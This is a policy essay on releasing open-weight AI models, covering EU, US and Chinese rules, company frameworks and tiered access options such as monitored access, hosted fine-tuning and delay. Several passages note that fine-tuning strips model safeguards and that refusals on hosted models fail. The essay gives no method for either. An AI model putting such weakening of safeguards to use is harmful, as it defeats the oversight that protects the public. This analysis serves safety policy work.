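Developers of models with systemic risk can comply with the EU's AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to both open and closed models. Developers that sign the code agree to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, test the model against that level and report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

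Their safeguards also have to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given the developer's release plans. This is hard to achieve with open weights, because no model-level safeguard has reliably survived fine-tuning. The Code's possible measures include staged access, which can mean withholding the weights at first. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model because open models are so hard to monitor. But the Code does not set a score at which a developer must withhold weights.

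Companies' own policies differ more. Anthropic applies stricter safeguards once it cannot rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use mass-casualty weapons. OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework to gpt-oss and delayed the release for safety reasons. Thinking Machines Lab weighed the marginal risk of Inkling. When Özcan and colleagues wrote, Meta had published no assessment of Llama 4 against its own framework, and the French developer Mistral had published only a policy for moderating inputs. The researchers note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

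The United States has so far mostly avoided restricting weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order asked the Department of Commerce to report on open models. In July 2024, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed thresholds and be ready to act. That advice was sensible when Llama 3.1 405B was among the strongest open models, but monitoring protects people only if someone acts when the evidence changes.

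In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government could sanction Chinese companies that had stolen American intellectual property. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries. The rule limits the chips foreign developers can use for training but does not restrict publishing weights. This is consistent with *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), which argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. A direct licensing system would also face a constitutional problem. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building in free-speech protections anyway.

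China would go further under export controls on 23 AI technologies that its commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October 2026. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model's weights and core technology would need a licence if the model was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, had at least two trillion parameters, or placed in the global top ten on a recognised ranking.

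The compute test would currently cover no models, since the largest Chinese models have used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The parameter test would cover four models released since mid-2024, including Kimi K3. The ranking test is the broadest and vaguest because it counts rankings for safety and training efficiency as well as capability, so a model could need a licence for being unusually safe.

ChinaTalk interprets these three tests as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes a separate ban that addresses misuse more directly. The ban covers technology for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems.

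China's draft AI export controls may not stop open releases. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says in its guide *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the ministries have proposed automatic licences for open-source release. Technology that is already public falls outside the controls, so developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreign customers could still use Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces.

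On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal. A temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect in October, but Akin considers its scope unsettled.

Some Chinese companies have begun to reduce their models' cyber abilities before release. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent did this with Hy4, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Whether this reduces the risk depends on how much fine-tuning it takes to restore those abilities, which a recovery curve on cyber tasks would show.

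### Steps short of full release

A developer has options between publishing the weights and keeping the model to itself. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, in which most models stay open and those above a defined danger threshold go only to approved users or into controlled environments. They leave it to AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity to set the thresholds. The indicators can help with that task.

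**Monitored access** means that people use the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests, keep logs and ban accounts. It suits a model whose score after malicious fine-tuning is near or above the danger threshold. Refusal and jailbreak tests become useful again here, and if the model also does badly on them, the developer should delay even monitored access. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed access is safe, since safeguards on hosted models fail too.

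**Hosted fine-tuning** lets customers adapt a copy of the model without receiving the weights. This preserves much of the commercial benefit of openness, but fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals, whether or not the customer intends it. The developer therefore has to screen the training data and repeat its refusal and capability tests on the modified copies. The strongest evidence for choosing this option is a recovery curve showing that the model becomes dangerous only after training on a kind of data that the developer can recognise and block.

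**Access for vetted users** serves researchers who need the weights themselves. Özcan and colleagues point to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data only to approved researchers who meet security standards. Weights are harder to protect because one leak is enough. If each of 100 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

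With ten recipients, it is just under 10%. Meta released its first LLaMA model with restrictions on users in 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite it as an example of how hard such restrictions are to enforce.

A sandbox lets researchers run experiments on the model without being able to copy it, so it is a safer way to give a large group access. It is the better choice when fine-tuning tests or an uplift trial suggest serious danger in biology. Greenblatt says that better access for safety researchers would substantially reduce the benefits of open weights, so a good sandbox would also weaken his case for full release.

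**Delay** helps when defenders can use the time. Before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. A model's success at exploiting recent flaws in widely used software is the indicator for delaying release. GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits from patches that had not yet reached users, so a delay of even a few weeks could help if software developers distributed the patches faster. The delay should end when most users have the patches, rather than on a date chosen in advance.

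A delay of a few weeks would achieve little in biology. Greenblatt thinks that much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, though not from models that can help invent new weapons. A developer worried about amateurs could wait for that screening before releasing its model, but this might take years, and a competitor might publish an equal model in the meantime. Open-weight models lag behind closed ones by four to eight months on most estimates, which gives governments some warning of when the defences need to be ready.

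The table summarises which evidence would justify each step.

| Step | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Full release | Score after malicious fine-tuning well below the threshold, and total added risk since a fixed date within the limit |
| Delay, then full release | Strong results on new software flaws that defenders can patch, with low scores in biology |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Danger appears only after training on data that the developer can screen |
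| Vetted users or a sandbox | Dangerous after fine-tuning, but with clear value for research or defence |
| Monitored access only | Dangerous or uncertain after fine-tuning, with safeguards that hold up against customers |
| No outside access | Dangerous, and safeguards fail even on the developer's own servers |

The table leaves out training compute because it is useful only for deciding how much testing a model needs. An uplift trial can support a wider or a more restricted release, but it justifies a wider one only if the upper end of the interval for the estimated uplift is acceptable.

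Developers can start with narrow access and widen it as evidence arrives, since every step except giving out the weights is reversible. Monitored access also gives them time to finish an uplift trial or a second fine-tuning experiment. It costs money because somebody has to run the servers and check the users. Özcan and colleagues argue that developers committed to openness should be prepared to pay for it. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may not be safe to open at any tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.
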